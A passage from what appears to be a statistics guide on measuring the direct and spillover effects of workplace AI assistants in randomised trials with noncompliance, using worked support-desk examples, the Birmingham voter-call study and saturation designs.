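This pattern arises because the pairs with two users include some people who gain less from the assistant. An analyst who mistook it for an interaction would report that two users in a pair get in each other's way.

The coefficient equals the interaction if nobody's use depends on the partner's offer, or if the effects are the same for every type. Kormos and colleagues also show how to put limits on the interaction when neither is true. One method is to decide how much the effects could plausibly differ between types. If the firm believes that group compliers gain between 0 and 6 tickets from their own use and pass on between 0 and 2, the last two terms of the formula together lie between −1.11 and 1.11. An estimate of −0.5 for b₃ is then compatible with an interaction from −1.61 to 0.61, so the firm cannot tell whether pairs of users help or hinder each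 other.

Another method makes weaker assumptions, including that results have a known maximum and that neither person's use of the treatment lowers the result when the other is not using it. That last assumption is hard to defend for salespeople who compete for customers.

### Standard errors and low take-up

Two agents who share a queue and a supervisor tend to have good and bad weeks together, so they provide less information than two unrelated agents. Standard errors should therefore be clustered by pair. In 100 pairs without offers, if the correlation between partners' results is 0.5, the standard error of the average result is √1.5 = 1.22 times as large as for 200 unrelated agents.

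The direct ratio compares this average with the average for agents who hold the only offer in their pair. Each of those agents comes from a different pair, so clustering matters for a single ratio only through the pairs without offers. It matters more when an analyst compares the direct effect with the spillover effect. Both estimates come from the same pairs and use the same comparison group, so their errors are correlated. The combined regression accounts for that correlation.

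Low take-up also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing the ITT comparison by take-up multiplies its uncertainty. When take-up is close to zero, small errors in estimated take-up can change the result a lot, and the usual interval of roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate becomes unreliable. This could matter for AI tools that few people try, such as the medical-device company's assistant, which reached 14.8% of employees in its first month.

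An Anderson-Rubin interval avoids dividing by take-up. For each possible effect b, the analyst subtracts b from the result of everyone who used the tool. If b is the true average effect, the adjusted averages should be equal with and without an offer, apart from chance. The 95% interval contains every b that satisfies

(ITT − b × take-up)² ≤ 3.84 × variance of (ITT − b × take-up)

Suppose an offer raises the average by 0.15 tickets, with a standard error of 0.06, and take-up is 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The estimate is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3 tickets. If the two errors are unrelated, the usual interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 and the Anderson-Rubin interval runs from 0.6 to 8.6. The Anderson-Rubin interval extends higher because true take-up could be well below 5%, in which case fewer users produced the same gain.

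If take-up is not significantly different from zero, the confidence interval may have no upper or lower limit. This is correct, because the data cannot rule out a very large effect on a handful of users. With two separate Wald ratios, the analyst can find each interval by solving a quadratic equation.

### The Birmingham phone calls

The voter-call experiment in Birmingham illustrates the method with real data. In *All in the Family*, Foos and de Rooij (2016) asked whether people who live together still discuss politics when they support different parties. They randomly assigned one registered voter per household to receive one of two phone messages or no call, and Labour Party volunteers made the calls. One message was openly partisan, naming Labour and its policies and attacking the main rival. The other avoided party competition and did not give the candidate's affiliation.

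Vazquez-Bare combines the two messages and analyses 9,860 people in 4,930 two-voter households. Being chosen for a call is the offer, taking the call is use, and voting in the 2012 election for the West Midlands police and crime commissioner is the outcome. Noncompliance is one-sided because the volunteers delivered the message only to people who were chosen. Of those people, 45.1% took the call. No household had two people chosen, so the regression leaves out the products.

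| Estimate, in percentage points | Effect of being chosen | Effect of taking the call | Usual 95% interval | Anderson-Rubin interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring housemates | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 to 7.8 | 0.1 to 7.8 |
| Direct | 3.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 to 11.7 | 1.8 to 12.1 |
| Spillover | 4.6 | 10.2 | 5.2 to 15.2 | 5.0 to 15.7 |

Each estimate in the column for taking the call is the matching estimate in the column for being chosen, divided by 0.451. Take-up was high enough that the two kinds of interval barely differ.

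The estimate that ignores housemates is too low because about 28% of its comparison group lived with someone chosen for a call. These calls raised the group's turnout by 0.28 × 4.6 = 1.3 points, the difference between 3.1 and 1.8 in the column for being chosen.

The estimates for the two messages are similar. The neutral call raised turnout by 6.6 percentage points directly and by 10.7 among housemates, while the partisan call raised it by 6.9 directly and by 9.6 among housemates. Vazquez-Bare shows that separate estimates like these are valid if people offered one version can take only that version or nothing. A firm could compare two AI assistants in the same way if workers offered one could not use the other.

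The estimated effect of the call is larger for housemates than for the people who took it, but the intervals overlap widely, so chance may account for some of the gap. Another reason is that the direct effect is for compliers, the people who would take the call, while the spillover effect is for everyone who lives with a complier, including many who would not have taken a call themselves. If being a complier is unrelated to living with one, a spillover of 6 points among compliers and 13.6 among the rest would average 10.2, and compliers would still respond more to their own call than to a housemate's.

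The calls plausibly affected housemates' votes through conversation. Foos and de Rooij found that the calls raised housemates' turnout, if anything, more when the housemate and the person called supported different parties, and more still when the message was partisan. They take this as a sign that the calls started discussions.

The exclusion restriction may also fail. The volunteers rang household landlines, so a housemate might have answered, learned about the election and voted, even though the chosen person never came to the phone. The analysis would attribute that vote to a call the chosen person did not take. If such votes made up 1 of the 4.6 points, the true spillover effect would be 3.6 / 0.451 = 8.0 points instead of 10.2.

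### Testing the assumptions

No test can prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but the data can reveal some violations. In the support desk example, suppose 10% of agents in pairs without offers resolve at least 25 tickets a week. For agents with the only offer in their pair, we can then calculate the percentage of the whole group who reach that level *without using the assistant*.

That share cannot exceed 10%, except by chance. The lottery gives both groups the same proportion of agents who would decline the assistant, and if the exclusion restriction holds, the offer does not change these agents' results. The group without offers contains these agents as well as the compliers. If the share with an offer were 14%, either the offer must have changed the results of people who did not use the assistant, or another assumption failed.

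The same rule applies to any range of results, such as fewer than 10 tickets, and to partners. Among agents whose partner was offered the assistant but who were not offered it themselves, the share who reach 25 tickets while the partner does not use it cannot exceed 10%.

The Birmingham data pass this test. The share of people who both voted and lived in a household where nobody took a call was 10.0 percentage points lower among the people chosen, and 8.9 points lower among their housemates, than among people in households where nobody was chosen. Both differences are statistically significant and have the sign that the assumptions require.

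If the assumptions hold, the 10.0-point figure is the share of all people who were compliers and would have voted without a call. Dividing it by the 45.1% of people who were compliers shows that about 22% of compliers would have voted without a call. The call raised their turnout by 6.8 points, to about 29%.

These large margins also mean that the test can detect little. If one person in a hundred had voted because they answered a call meant for a housemate who never came to the phone, that effect would have lowered the second difference from 9.9 points to 8.9, and the data would have passed the test either way.

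The test can miss larger breaches of the exclusion restriction when the share of compliers is higher, because compliers are missing from the non-users in the group with offers. Suppose half of the agents at the support desk are compliers, and half of the agents who reach 25 tickets without AI are compliers too. Training could then double the share of the group who are decliners and reach that level, from 5% to 10%, and the test would still pass. The test is therefore better at detecting breaches when take-up is low, which is also when a small breach distorts the ratios most.

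## When workers without an offer use AI anyway

At the support desk, the ratios recover an own effect of 3 and a partner effect of 1 only if nobody without an offer uses the tool. A firm that refuses a worker a licence can't easily stop that worker from opening a public chatbot on a phone.

Many workers already use AI tools. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers used it at least once a month.

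The problem varies by job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79% of software developers used generative AI for work, but only 8% of receptionists did. Use also doesn't depend entirely on employers. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in Gallup's second-quarter survey, 52% of workers used AI in their jobs, while 47% said their organisation had introduced AI tools. At least 5% of workers therefore used AI without knowing of any AI tools introduced by their employer.

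A firm could forbid AI to everyone without an offer, but that can distort a trial in another way. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 57 experienced open-source programmers list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which they could not use AI.

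In early 2025, METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the later experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among ten returning programmers and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

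If a firm lets workers keep their chatbots, it has to decide whether chatbot use counts as use.

### Counting only the trial's own tool

The firm can define use as use of its own assistant, regardless of what other AI a worker uses. Noncompliance is then one-sided as long as the firm prevents workers without an offer from using the assistant. It can tie each licence to a personal login, block everyone else, and check the logs for shared accounts. Without such controls, workers may obtain licences they were not offered, as some did in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial.

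The two ratios are still valid, but they measure different effects. Y(0,0) is now a worker's result when neither partner uses the firm's assistant, even if both use chatbots, so the direct effect is the gain from adding the assistant to whatever AI the worker already uses.

Suppose the assistant raises an agent's output from 20 tickets a week to 23, and a public chatbot raises it to 22. Suppose also that agents who adopt the assistant give up the chatbot. The table shows how the direct effect changes as chatbots spread and improve.

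| AI that compliers already use | Calculation | Direct effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 − 20 | 3.0 |
| 60% use the chatbot | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 | 1.8 |
| 60% use a chatbot as good as the assistant | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 | 1.2 |

The assistant is equally good in every row, so two trials of the same product a year apart could give different answers and both be correct. The figure of 1.8 would suit a firm deciding whether to buy the assistant for staff who have chatbots, but it would understate the effect of AI as a whole on their output.

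A survey of chatbot use before the lottery would make the estimate easier to interpret, because the firm could then estimate the effect separately for agents who already used a chatbot and those who did not. In the second row, these estimates would be 1 and 3.

### When an offer changes the use of other tools

If an agent drops a chatbot because the assistant is better, this does not violate the exclusion restriction, since the change results from using the assistant. The same is true if using the assistant leads an agent to try other tools. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied generative AI to more tasks and that factors that encouraged its use at work also predicted its use outside work, which is consistent with this kind of learning. If an agent opens a chatbot after watching a partner use the assistant, any gain is part of the spillover effect.

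The restriction fails when an offer changes chatbot use among agents who decline the assistant. Suppose the firm protects customer data by banning public chatbots for everyone offered a licence. Half of the agents with an offer decline the assistant, and 40% of those decliners lose a chatbot that added 2 tickets a week to their output. This lowers the average among agents with an offer by 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 tickets a week. With take-up of 50%, the direct ratio falls by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 tickets a week.

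Workers who lose the lottery can cause a similar error. If 10% of agents without an offer respond by paying for a chatbot that adds 2 tickets to their own output, the comparison group's average rises by 0.2 and the direct ratio falls by 0.4.

The firm can avoid the first problem by applying the same chatbot rules to everyone. It can also check for either problem by treating chatbot use as an outcome in the test from the previous section. Suppose 40% of agents in pairs without offers do not use a chatbot. Among agents with the only offer in their pair, the share who use neither the assistant nor a chatbot should then be at most 40%, apart from chance variation. If a ban stopped everyone who declined the offer from using chatbots, that share would be 50%, which is above the limit and would show a violation.

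### Counting any use of AI

A firm that wants to know the effect of AI in general could instead count any AI use as take-up, including use of public chatbots. Noncompliance is then two-sided, because some workers with an offer don't use AI and some without an offer do. The workers can now include two types that one-sided noncompliance ruled out. Always-takers use a chatbot even without an offer, and social-interaction compliers might open one after seeing a partner's new assistant.

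If the monotonicity ordering holds, the firm can still calculate the share of each type. The share of always-takers is the rate of use in pairs where neither worker has an offer. The share of social-interaction compliers is the increase in a worker's rate of use when only the partner has an offer. The share of compliers is the further increase when the worker has the offer instead of the partner, and the share of group compliers is any additional increase when both have offers.

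These calculations need a record of all AI use, but the firm has no logs of AI use on private phones. Surveys also miss some use. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

Counting any use also treats the assistant and the chatbot as the same thing. An always-taker who switches from a chatbot to a better assistant has D = 1 throughout, so the offer improves that worker's results without changing D. This violates the exclusion restriction, as it does when a light user becomes a regular one. If half of all workers are always-takers and each gains 1 ticket by switching, the ITT rises by 0.5 tickets. If the offer brings only 20% of workers into use, the ratio is too high by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 tickets.

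### What the direct comparison contains

Even if all AI tools are equally good, the direct comparison may no longer isolate the effect of a worker's own use. In Lemma 1, Vazquez-Bare splits the comparison into five effects, which differ in who starts using AI because of the worker's offer.

| Worker's type | Partner's type | Who starts using AI | Effect on the worker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier or social-interaction complier | Complier, group complier or never-taker | The worker | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) |
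| Complier or social-interaction complier | Social-interaction complier | Both | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Complier or social-interaction complier | Always-taker | The worker | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) |
| Group complier or never-taker | Social-interaction complier | The partner | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Always-taker | Social-interaction complier | The partner | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) |

In all other pairs, the worker's offer changes nothing. The direct comparison is the sum of the five effects, each multiplied by the share of workers it applies to.

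Always-takers alone do little to distort the estimates. If there are no social-interaction compliers, offering AI to a worker never leads the partner to start using it, so only the effects of the worker's own use remain. The direct ratio is then the average effect of own use on compliers, some of whose partners already use AI. The spillover ratio is still the average spillover effect on workers whose partners are compliers.

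When some workers are social-interaction compliers, a worker's offer can affect the worker's result through the partner's AI use as well as the worker's own. Vazquez-Bare points out that this can invalidate an otherwise valid instrument. A firm can check for this problem by comparing AI use between workers without offers whose partners have one and workers without offers whose partners do not.

### A desk with social-interaction compliers

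Suppose an agent's own use of AI still adds 3 tickets a week and the partner's use adds 1. Now 40% of agents are compliers, 20% are social-interaction compliers and 40% are never-takers. An agent's type is unrelated to the partner's type.

| Own offer, partner's offer | Agents using AI | Partners using AI | Mean tickets per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0% | 0% | 20.0 |
| (1,0) | 60% | 20% | 22.0 |
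| (0,1) | 20% | 60% | 21.2 |
| (1,1) | 60% | 60% | 22.4 |

When only the agent has an offer, compliers and social-interaction compliers use AI, which makes 60% of agents. So do the 20% of partners who are social-interaction compliers. The mean is 20 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 22.0. An analyst who applies the two ratios gets

Direct ratio = (22.0 − 20.0) / 0.6 = 3.33

Spillover ratio = (21.2 − 20.0) / 0.6 = 2.0

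The spillover ratio is twice the true spillover effect. When only the partner has an offer, the partner's use adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 tickets to the agent's average. Agents who start using AI themselves add another 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which the ratio wrongly includes as spillover.

The same error could hide a harmful effect. If partners competed for tickets and each partner's use reduced the agent's count by 1 ticket, the loss of 0.6 would cancel the gain of 0.6 and the spillover ratio would be zero.

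Lemma 1 shows where the direct ratio of 3.33 comes from. The agent's offer brings only the agent into use in 48% of cases, both members in 12%, and only the partner in 8%. The sum is

0.48 × 3 + 0.12 × 4 + 0.08 × 1 = 2.0

These shares add up to 68%, but the analyst divides by the 60% of agents who start using AI. The weights therefore add up to more than one, so the ratio is not a true average of the effects. Always-takers would not change this. If half of the never-takers were always-takers instead, all four means would rise by 0.8 and both ratios would stay the same.

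### Using both offers at once

Since each offer can change both partners' use, the analyst can estimate the two effects together. With b₁ and b₂ again standing for the effects of own use and the partner's use, the means for pairs with one offer give two equations:

Only the agent has an offer: 2.0 = 0.6 × b₁ + 0.2 × b₂

Only the partner has an offer: 1.2 = 0.2 × b₁ + 0.6 × b₂

Their solution is b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1. A 2SLS regression does this calculation if it includes both workers' use and has both offers as instruments.

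The method works here because the effects are the same for everyone and add together. The first equation includes the own effect for both compliers and social-interaction compliers, while the second includes it only for social-interaction compliers. The analyst can use b₁ for both only if the two types gain equally from using AI.

Suppose instead that compliers gain 4 tickets from their own use and social-interaction compliers gain 1. The average gain across workers of the two types is still 3, so the left side of the first equation stays at 2.0. The left side of the second falls to 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. In a trial where no pair has two offers, 2SLS then gives b₁ = 3.25 and b₂ = 0.25, although each partner who uses AI still adds 1 ticket.

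| Gain for compliers | Gain for social-interaction compliers | Estimated own effect | Estimated partner effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 3.375 | −0.125 |

In the last row, the estimated partner effect even has the wrong sign. A larger trial would not fix this, because there are more unknown effects than equations. It is plausible that workers gain unequally from AI, since those who use it only after a partner's example may need it less.

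### Assuming that a partner's type does not matter

Without spillovers, analysts can separate the types using offers and use together. For example, anyone who uses AI without an offer is an always-taker. In pairs, that worker might instead be a social-interaction complier responding to the partner's offer. Vazquez-Bare shows that data on offers and use are generally not enough to separate the types in pairs, even if there are no always-takers.

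He therefore proposes an extra assumption, *independence of peers' types*. Among workers of the same type, potential outcomes must be unrelated to the partner's type. For instance, compliers who work with never-takers must have the same average potential outcomes as compliers who work with other compliers.

Return to the desk where compliers gain 4 tickets and social-interaction compliers gain 1. Suppose compliers average 21 tickets without AI, never-takers 20 and social-interaction compliers 18, so the overall average is still 20. The analyst begins with agents whose partner has the pair's only offer and does not use AI:

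- The agents who use AI are all social-interaction compliers, and they average 19 tickets.
- The agents who do not use AI are compliers and never-takers, who make up 80% of all agents, and they average 20.5.

Under the assumption, these averages also apply to agents of the same types with other partners. Social-interaction compliers must therefore average (20 − 0.8 × 20.5) / 0.2 = 18 tickets without AI, so their gain is 19 − 18 = 1. Similar subtractions give compliers a gain of 4.

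The analyst finds the partner effect from agents who have no offer and do not use AI, but whose partners have an offer. These agents average 21.5 tickets if the partner uses AI and 20.5 if the partner does not, so the partner effect is 1 ticket.

This last step compares people by what their partners chose to do, which is usually unreliable. If staff choose whom they work with, strong agents may pair up with other strong agents who also like new tools. An agent whose partner uses AI might then do better even if the partner's use had no effect.

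Random pairing makes the assumption more credible because it stops similar people from pairing up. A call centre could assign partners by lottery some weeks before making any offers. The estimates would then apply to newly formed pairs, who may share less than long-time colleagues.

Even with random pairing, some partners may be more helpful than others. If the agents most willing to use AI are also the most generous with advice, their partners will do better even without AI. The assumption also fails if compliers pass on more useful answers than social-interaction compliers do.

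The firm can partly check the assumption. If there are no group compliers, every agent who declines an offer is a never-taker. Nobody uses AI in pairs where both members decline an offer, or in pairs where one member declines and the other has no offer and does not use AI. The agents who decline should therefore have the same average outcome in both kinds of pair. A difference would suggest that the partner's type matters.

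### Calculating a range

An analyst who doubts that assumption can calculate a range for each effect instead of a single figure. Nibbering and Oosterveen derive such ranges for pairs with two-sided noncompliance. They assume that if an offer does not change a worker's own use, it does not change the partner's use either. This *irrelevance* assumption is reasonable if workers copy partners who use AI, but not if they start using it merely because a partner has a licence.

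Under the irrelevance assumption, a worker's offer cannot lead only their partner to start using AI. It may still lead both to start, and then the trial provides no data on how the worker would do as the pair's only user.

Suppose that at another desk, 50% of agents start using AI because of their own offer. These agents would average 20 tickets if neither they nor their partners used AI. They include 40% of all agents whose partners don't start, and who average 23 tickets with AI. The partners of the other 10% start too, so we don't know what those agents would average if only they used AI.

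To find the lower limit, the analyst assumes that this 10% would do no better than never-takers with never-taker partners, who average 18 tickets. To find the upper limit, the analyst assumes they would do as well as always-takers whose partners do not use AI, who average 25. The range for the direct effect is then

Lower limit = (0.4 × 23 + 0.1 × 18) / 0.5 − 20 = 2.0

Upper limit = (0.4 × 23 + 0.1 × 25) / 0.5 − 20 = 3.4

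If only 2% of agents had partners who started too, the range would narrow to about 2.8 to 3.1. If no partner started, the range would shrink to a single estimate.

These limits require that using AI does not lower a worker's own results on average, and that workers who are more likely to use it have potential outcomes at least as good as the others'. The partner's use may help or harm the worker. Both requirements can fail. METR's early-2025 experiment found that AI slowed programmers down, and at Alibaba the agents with lower ratings used the assistant more. An analyst could instead replace the unknown results with the lowest and highest possible ones. That may work for a customer rating between 1 and 5, but ticket counts have no natural maximum. Nibbering and Oosterveen have not yet applied their method to real data.

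If irrelevance holds, giving a worker an offer does not increase the share of workers who do not use AI but whose partners do, and the firm can check this. At the desk with 40% compliers and 20% social-interaction compliers, an agent's offer raises this share from zero to 8%, because some never-takers have partners who start using AI in response to that offer alone. Irrelevance therefore fails there, and the analyst cannot use these limits.

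At a desk where agents instead copy their partners' use, irrelevance may hold, but random pairing no longer makes partners' types unrelated. An agent who copies would be a social-interaction complier when paired with a complier, because the partner's offer leads to use that the agent can copy, but an ordinary complier when paired with a never-taker. Ordinary compliers with never-taker partners would therefore include these imitators, while those with complier partners would not. If imitators gain less from AI than other compliers, independence of peers' types fails.

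## Choosing who gets an offer: pairs, larger teams and sample size

A firm designs its lottery before it knows who will use the tool, and the design limits which effects can be estimated later. For example, if no pair receives two offers, the firm cannot use the trial to measure the effect of both members having a licence.

### Four lotteries for pairs

Both Wald ratios require pairs with one offer and pairs with none. Estimating the effect of a full rollout requires comparing pairs in which both members have offers to pairs with none.

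| Lottery | Offers per pair | Direct and spillover effects of use | Effect of offering the tool to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | None, one or two | Yes | Yes |
| One offer or none | None or one | Yes | No |
| Both or neither | None or two | No | Yes |
| Exactly one offer | One | Only the difference between them | No |

With independent coin flips, researchers can also estimate the share of group compliers. But a quarter of the pairs get two offers, and those pairs are not used in either ratio.

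The Birmingham phone experiment used the one-offer-or-none lottery. Vazquez-Bare's estimates imply that about 43% of the households had someone chosen for a call.

For both-or-neither lotteries, Kang and Keele prove in *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* that no function of the data gives unbiased estimates of the separate direct and spillover effects when some people decline the offer. In their example, a trial in Kenya offered deworming medicine to every pupil in randomly chosen schools. Pupils who skipped the medicine could still benefit, because classmates who took it spread fewer worms. But no pupil got the offer without their classmates getting it too, so the trial could not show the effect of treating one pupil alone.

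### How many pairs a trial needs

Suppose agents' weekly tickets have a standard deviation of 6, and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% significance test. To pass the test, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen four times in five, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n unrelated workers in each of the two groups, this requires

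n = 2 × 2.8² × 6² / ITT² ≈ 565 / ITT²

The firm needs about 250 workers per group to detect the direct intention-to-treat (ITT) difference at the support desk, which is 1.5 tickets. It needs about 2,260 per group to detect the spillover difference of 0.5 tickets. That is nine times as many because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The required sample grows quickly as take-up falls. The ITT difference is take-up multiplied by the effect of use, so halving take-up from 50% to 25% halves the spillover difference to 0.25 tickets. The standard error must then halve too. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the firm needs four times as many workers, about 9,040 in each group. At the 14.8% take-up that the medical-device company had in its first month, the firm would need about 25,800 in each group.

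The calculation so far treats all workers' results as unrelated. As with the standard errors, only the group in pairs without offers needs an adjustment. If the correlation between partners' results is 0.5, that group must be 1.5 times as large. The spillover comparison then needs 1,695 pairs without offers (3,390 workers) and 2,260 pairs with one offer. The total is about 7,900 workers, slightly more than the 7,137 in the Copilot trial.

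The next table gives the total number of pairs for each lottery, with the same correlation of 0.5. If a lottery has two groups, the table assumes that the firm divides the pairs equally between them.

| Lottery | Direct ITT of 1.5 | Spillover ITT of 0.5 | Full-rollout ITT of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 630 | 5,650 | 290 |
| One offer or none | 440 | 3,960 | Not possible |
| Both or neither | Not possible | Not possible | 150 |

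A fairly small trial is enough for a firm that only wants to know what a full rollout would achieve, but measuring the spillover requires a large one.

The firm can also set the proportions by drawing lots among pairs. With 1,695 pairs without offers, 2,260 with one and about 40 with two, all three comparisons would have at least 80% power. This design needs about 4,000 pairs, compared with 5,650 for coin flips. However, 40 or so two-offer pairs would be too few to show whether two licences have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. At the support desk that extra gain is 0.4 tickets, and detecting it with coin flips would take about 21,200 pairs.

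Giving exactly one offer to every pair lets the analyst estimate only the difference between the direct and spillover effects. This takes comparatively few pairs because comparing partners cancels the good and bad weeks they share. With 283 pairs, the analyst can detect the difference of 1.0 ticket between partners.

A trial with 80% power can still measure an effect imprecisely. If the estimate equals the true effect, the 95% interval runs from 30% to 170% of that effect. For the direct effect of 3 tickets, the interval is 0.9 to 5.1 tickets. A firm that needs to know whether the gain covers the price of a licence may want a much larger sample than one that only needs to rule out zero.

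Adjusting for records from before the trial can reduce the number of workers needed. If past tickets have a correlation of 0.7 with tickets during the trial, the adjustment removes 0.7² = 49% of the variance and roughly halves that number. The firm can also raise take-up by training everyone before the lottery. Raising it from 50% to 70% would reduce the number of workers needed by about as much, but the estimates would then describe the larger group of people who use the tool after training.

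### Why larger teams are harder

In a pair, anyone who uses the tool while holding the only offer is a complier. The same is true in a larger team if only one member has an offer. A firm could therefore give each team one offer or none and apply the same two ratios to the person with the offer and to that person's coworkers. This would estimate the effect of having one user in the team, but most firms want to know what happens when many people have access.

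Once a team has two or more offers, one-sided noncompliance is no longer enough to identify each worker's compliance type. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe form a team. Ana and Ben have offers, but only Ana uses the assistant. Ana may be a complier, or she may be a group complier who uses it only because Ben also has an offer. Ben may be a never-taker, or he may be a group complier who would start if Chloe also had an offer. Vazquez-Bare points out that researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from the data.

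The confusion matters if different types of worker have different effects on Chloe. Suppose that the types are unrelated within teams and that, as at the support desk, 50% of workers are compliers and another 10% start using the assistant when one coworker also has an offer. With two offers, exactly one of Ana and Ben uses it in 48% of teams, and both do in 36%. Chloe gains 1 ticket if the only user is a complier, 0.25 if it is a group complier, and 1.5 if both use it. The only user is a complier in 40% of teams and a group complier in 8%, so her average gain is

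0.40 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 1.5 = 0.96

In teams with one offer, a single user adds 1 ticket. If the analyst applies that figure to the 48% of teams with a single user, 0.96 − 0.48 = 0.48 tickets remain for the teams with two users. Dividing by 0.36, the share of teams with two users, gives an estimate of 1.33 tickets, while the true value is 1.5.

The number of types also grows with the team. Even if only the number of coworkers with offers matters, not who they are, group compliers in a team of ten may need anywhere from one to nine coworkers with offers before they use the tool. With compliers and never-takers, that makes 11 types under one-sided noncompliance, compared with three in a pair.

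Coin flips also become less useful in larger teams. The chance that nobody in a team of ten receives an offer is 1 in 1,024, so a trial with 1,000 such teams would have about one team to serve as the comparison group. Vazquez-Bare's 2017 paper shows that the reliability of estimates depends on the number of effects relative to the sample size, and on how the lottery spreads people across the possible combinations of offers. It also shows that a common shortcut, regressing outcomes on the average treatment of a person's peers, can give some spillover effects a negative weight.

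### Randomised saturation

The usual solution is to randomise in two stages. The first lottery assigns each team a saturation, which is the share of its members who will receive offers. The second chooses those members. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, set out the procedure in general form. A firm would follow these steps:

1. Fix the list of teams before the trial.
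2. Choose the saturations and the number of teams at each.
3. Draw lots to assign the saturations to teams.
4. Turn each saturation into a number of offers, using a rounding rule chosen in advance. Half of a team of seven might mean three offers.
5. Draw lots within each team for that number of offers.
6. Record use and results for everyone, including workers without offers.

With 100 teams of ten and 20 teams at each of five saturations, the firm would have these groups:

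| Saturation | Teams | Workers with an offer | Workers without an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| 100% | 20 | 200 | 0 |

Comparing teams where everyone gets an offer with teams where no one does gives the effect of a full rollout. Comparing workers without offers across teams with different shares of offers gives the effect of coworkers' offers. In teams where only some workers get offers, comparing those with and without offers gives the effect of a worker's own offer at roughly that team's level of access.

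*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* explains how varying the share of people who get offers can reveal spillovers, using a French trial of job-placement services by Crépon and colleagues. The trial varied this share across local labour markets. If job seekers did not affect each other, the programme would have the same effect at every share. A larger effect when fewer people take part suggests that participants are partly taking jobs from other job seekers. The effect of an AI assistant could follow the same pattern among sales staff who compete for the same customers.

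Saturation trials need many teams, because the first lottery assigns whole teams. If any two teammates' results have a correlation of r, the average of m workers in a team has a variance of

SD² × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m

If tickets per worker have a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the variance of a team's average is 10.1 for the five workers without offers in a team at 50% saturation (the share of workers offered access) and 6.8 for the ten in a team at 0%. With 20 teams at each of these saturations, the spillover would have to be about 2.6 tickets for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a spillover of 0.5 tickets would take about 530 teams at each saturation. A firm with 100 teams would do better to use two or three saturations than five, although it would then learn less about how the spillover changes as access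 spreads.

### From offers to use in teams

A saturation trial measures the effects of offers without any assumption about who uses the tool. To estimate the effects of use, the analyst has to assume some limit on how coworkers' offers can change a worker's own use.

The simplest restriction is to assume that each person's use depends only on their own offer, not on their coworkers' offers. Kang and Imbens (2016) make this assumption in *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference*. It rules out group compliers and social-interaction compliers, and it lets them estimate what they call local average network effects, which extend the average effect on compliers to settings where people affect each other's outcomes.

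Imai, Jiang and Malani (2021), in *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Experiments*, allow coworkers' offers to change a worker's use, but assume that if a worker's own offer does not change that worker's use, it does not change the worker's outcome either. The analyst can then calculate a Wald ratio at each saturation by dividing the difference in outcomes between workers with and without offers by the difference in their use. This ratio is the average effect on compliers of their own offer at that saturation.

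This condition fails at the support desk because offering the assistant to a never-taker can lead a partner who already has an offer to start using it. This is partly why the ratio was 3.17 rather than 3 among workers whose partners had offers.

#### Comparing teams with the same share of compliers

DiTraglia, García-Jimeno and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying causal effects in experiments with spillovers and non-compliance*, return to the assumption that use depends only on a worker's own offer, and add one-sided noncompliance, which leaves only compliers and never-takers. In the linear version of their model, a worker's outcome is

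Y = α + β × D + γ × D̄ + δ × D × D̄

D̄ is the share of coworkers who use the tool. All four coefficients can vary across workers, and they may be related to whether the worker or the coworkers are compliers. For a worker who does not use the tool, γ is the gain when the share of coworkers using it rises from none to all. The direct effect of the worker's own use is β + δ × D̄, so it can grow or shrink as more coworkers use the tool.

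The average γ can be estimated from workers without offers, using their team's saturation as an instrument for D̄, provided the spillover is not larger or smaller in teams with many compliers. If half of the teams are keen, half are reluctant and the spillover differs between the two groups, comparing workers without offers at saturations of 25% and 75% does not give the average γ.

| Team | Share of compliers | Coworkers using the tool at 25% | At 75% | Rise in tickets | True γ |
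|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80% | 20% | 60% | 0.8 | 2 |
| Reluctant | 40% | 10% | 30% | 0.2 | 1 |

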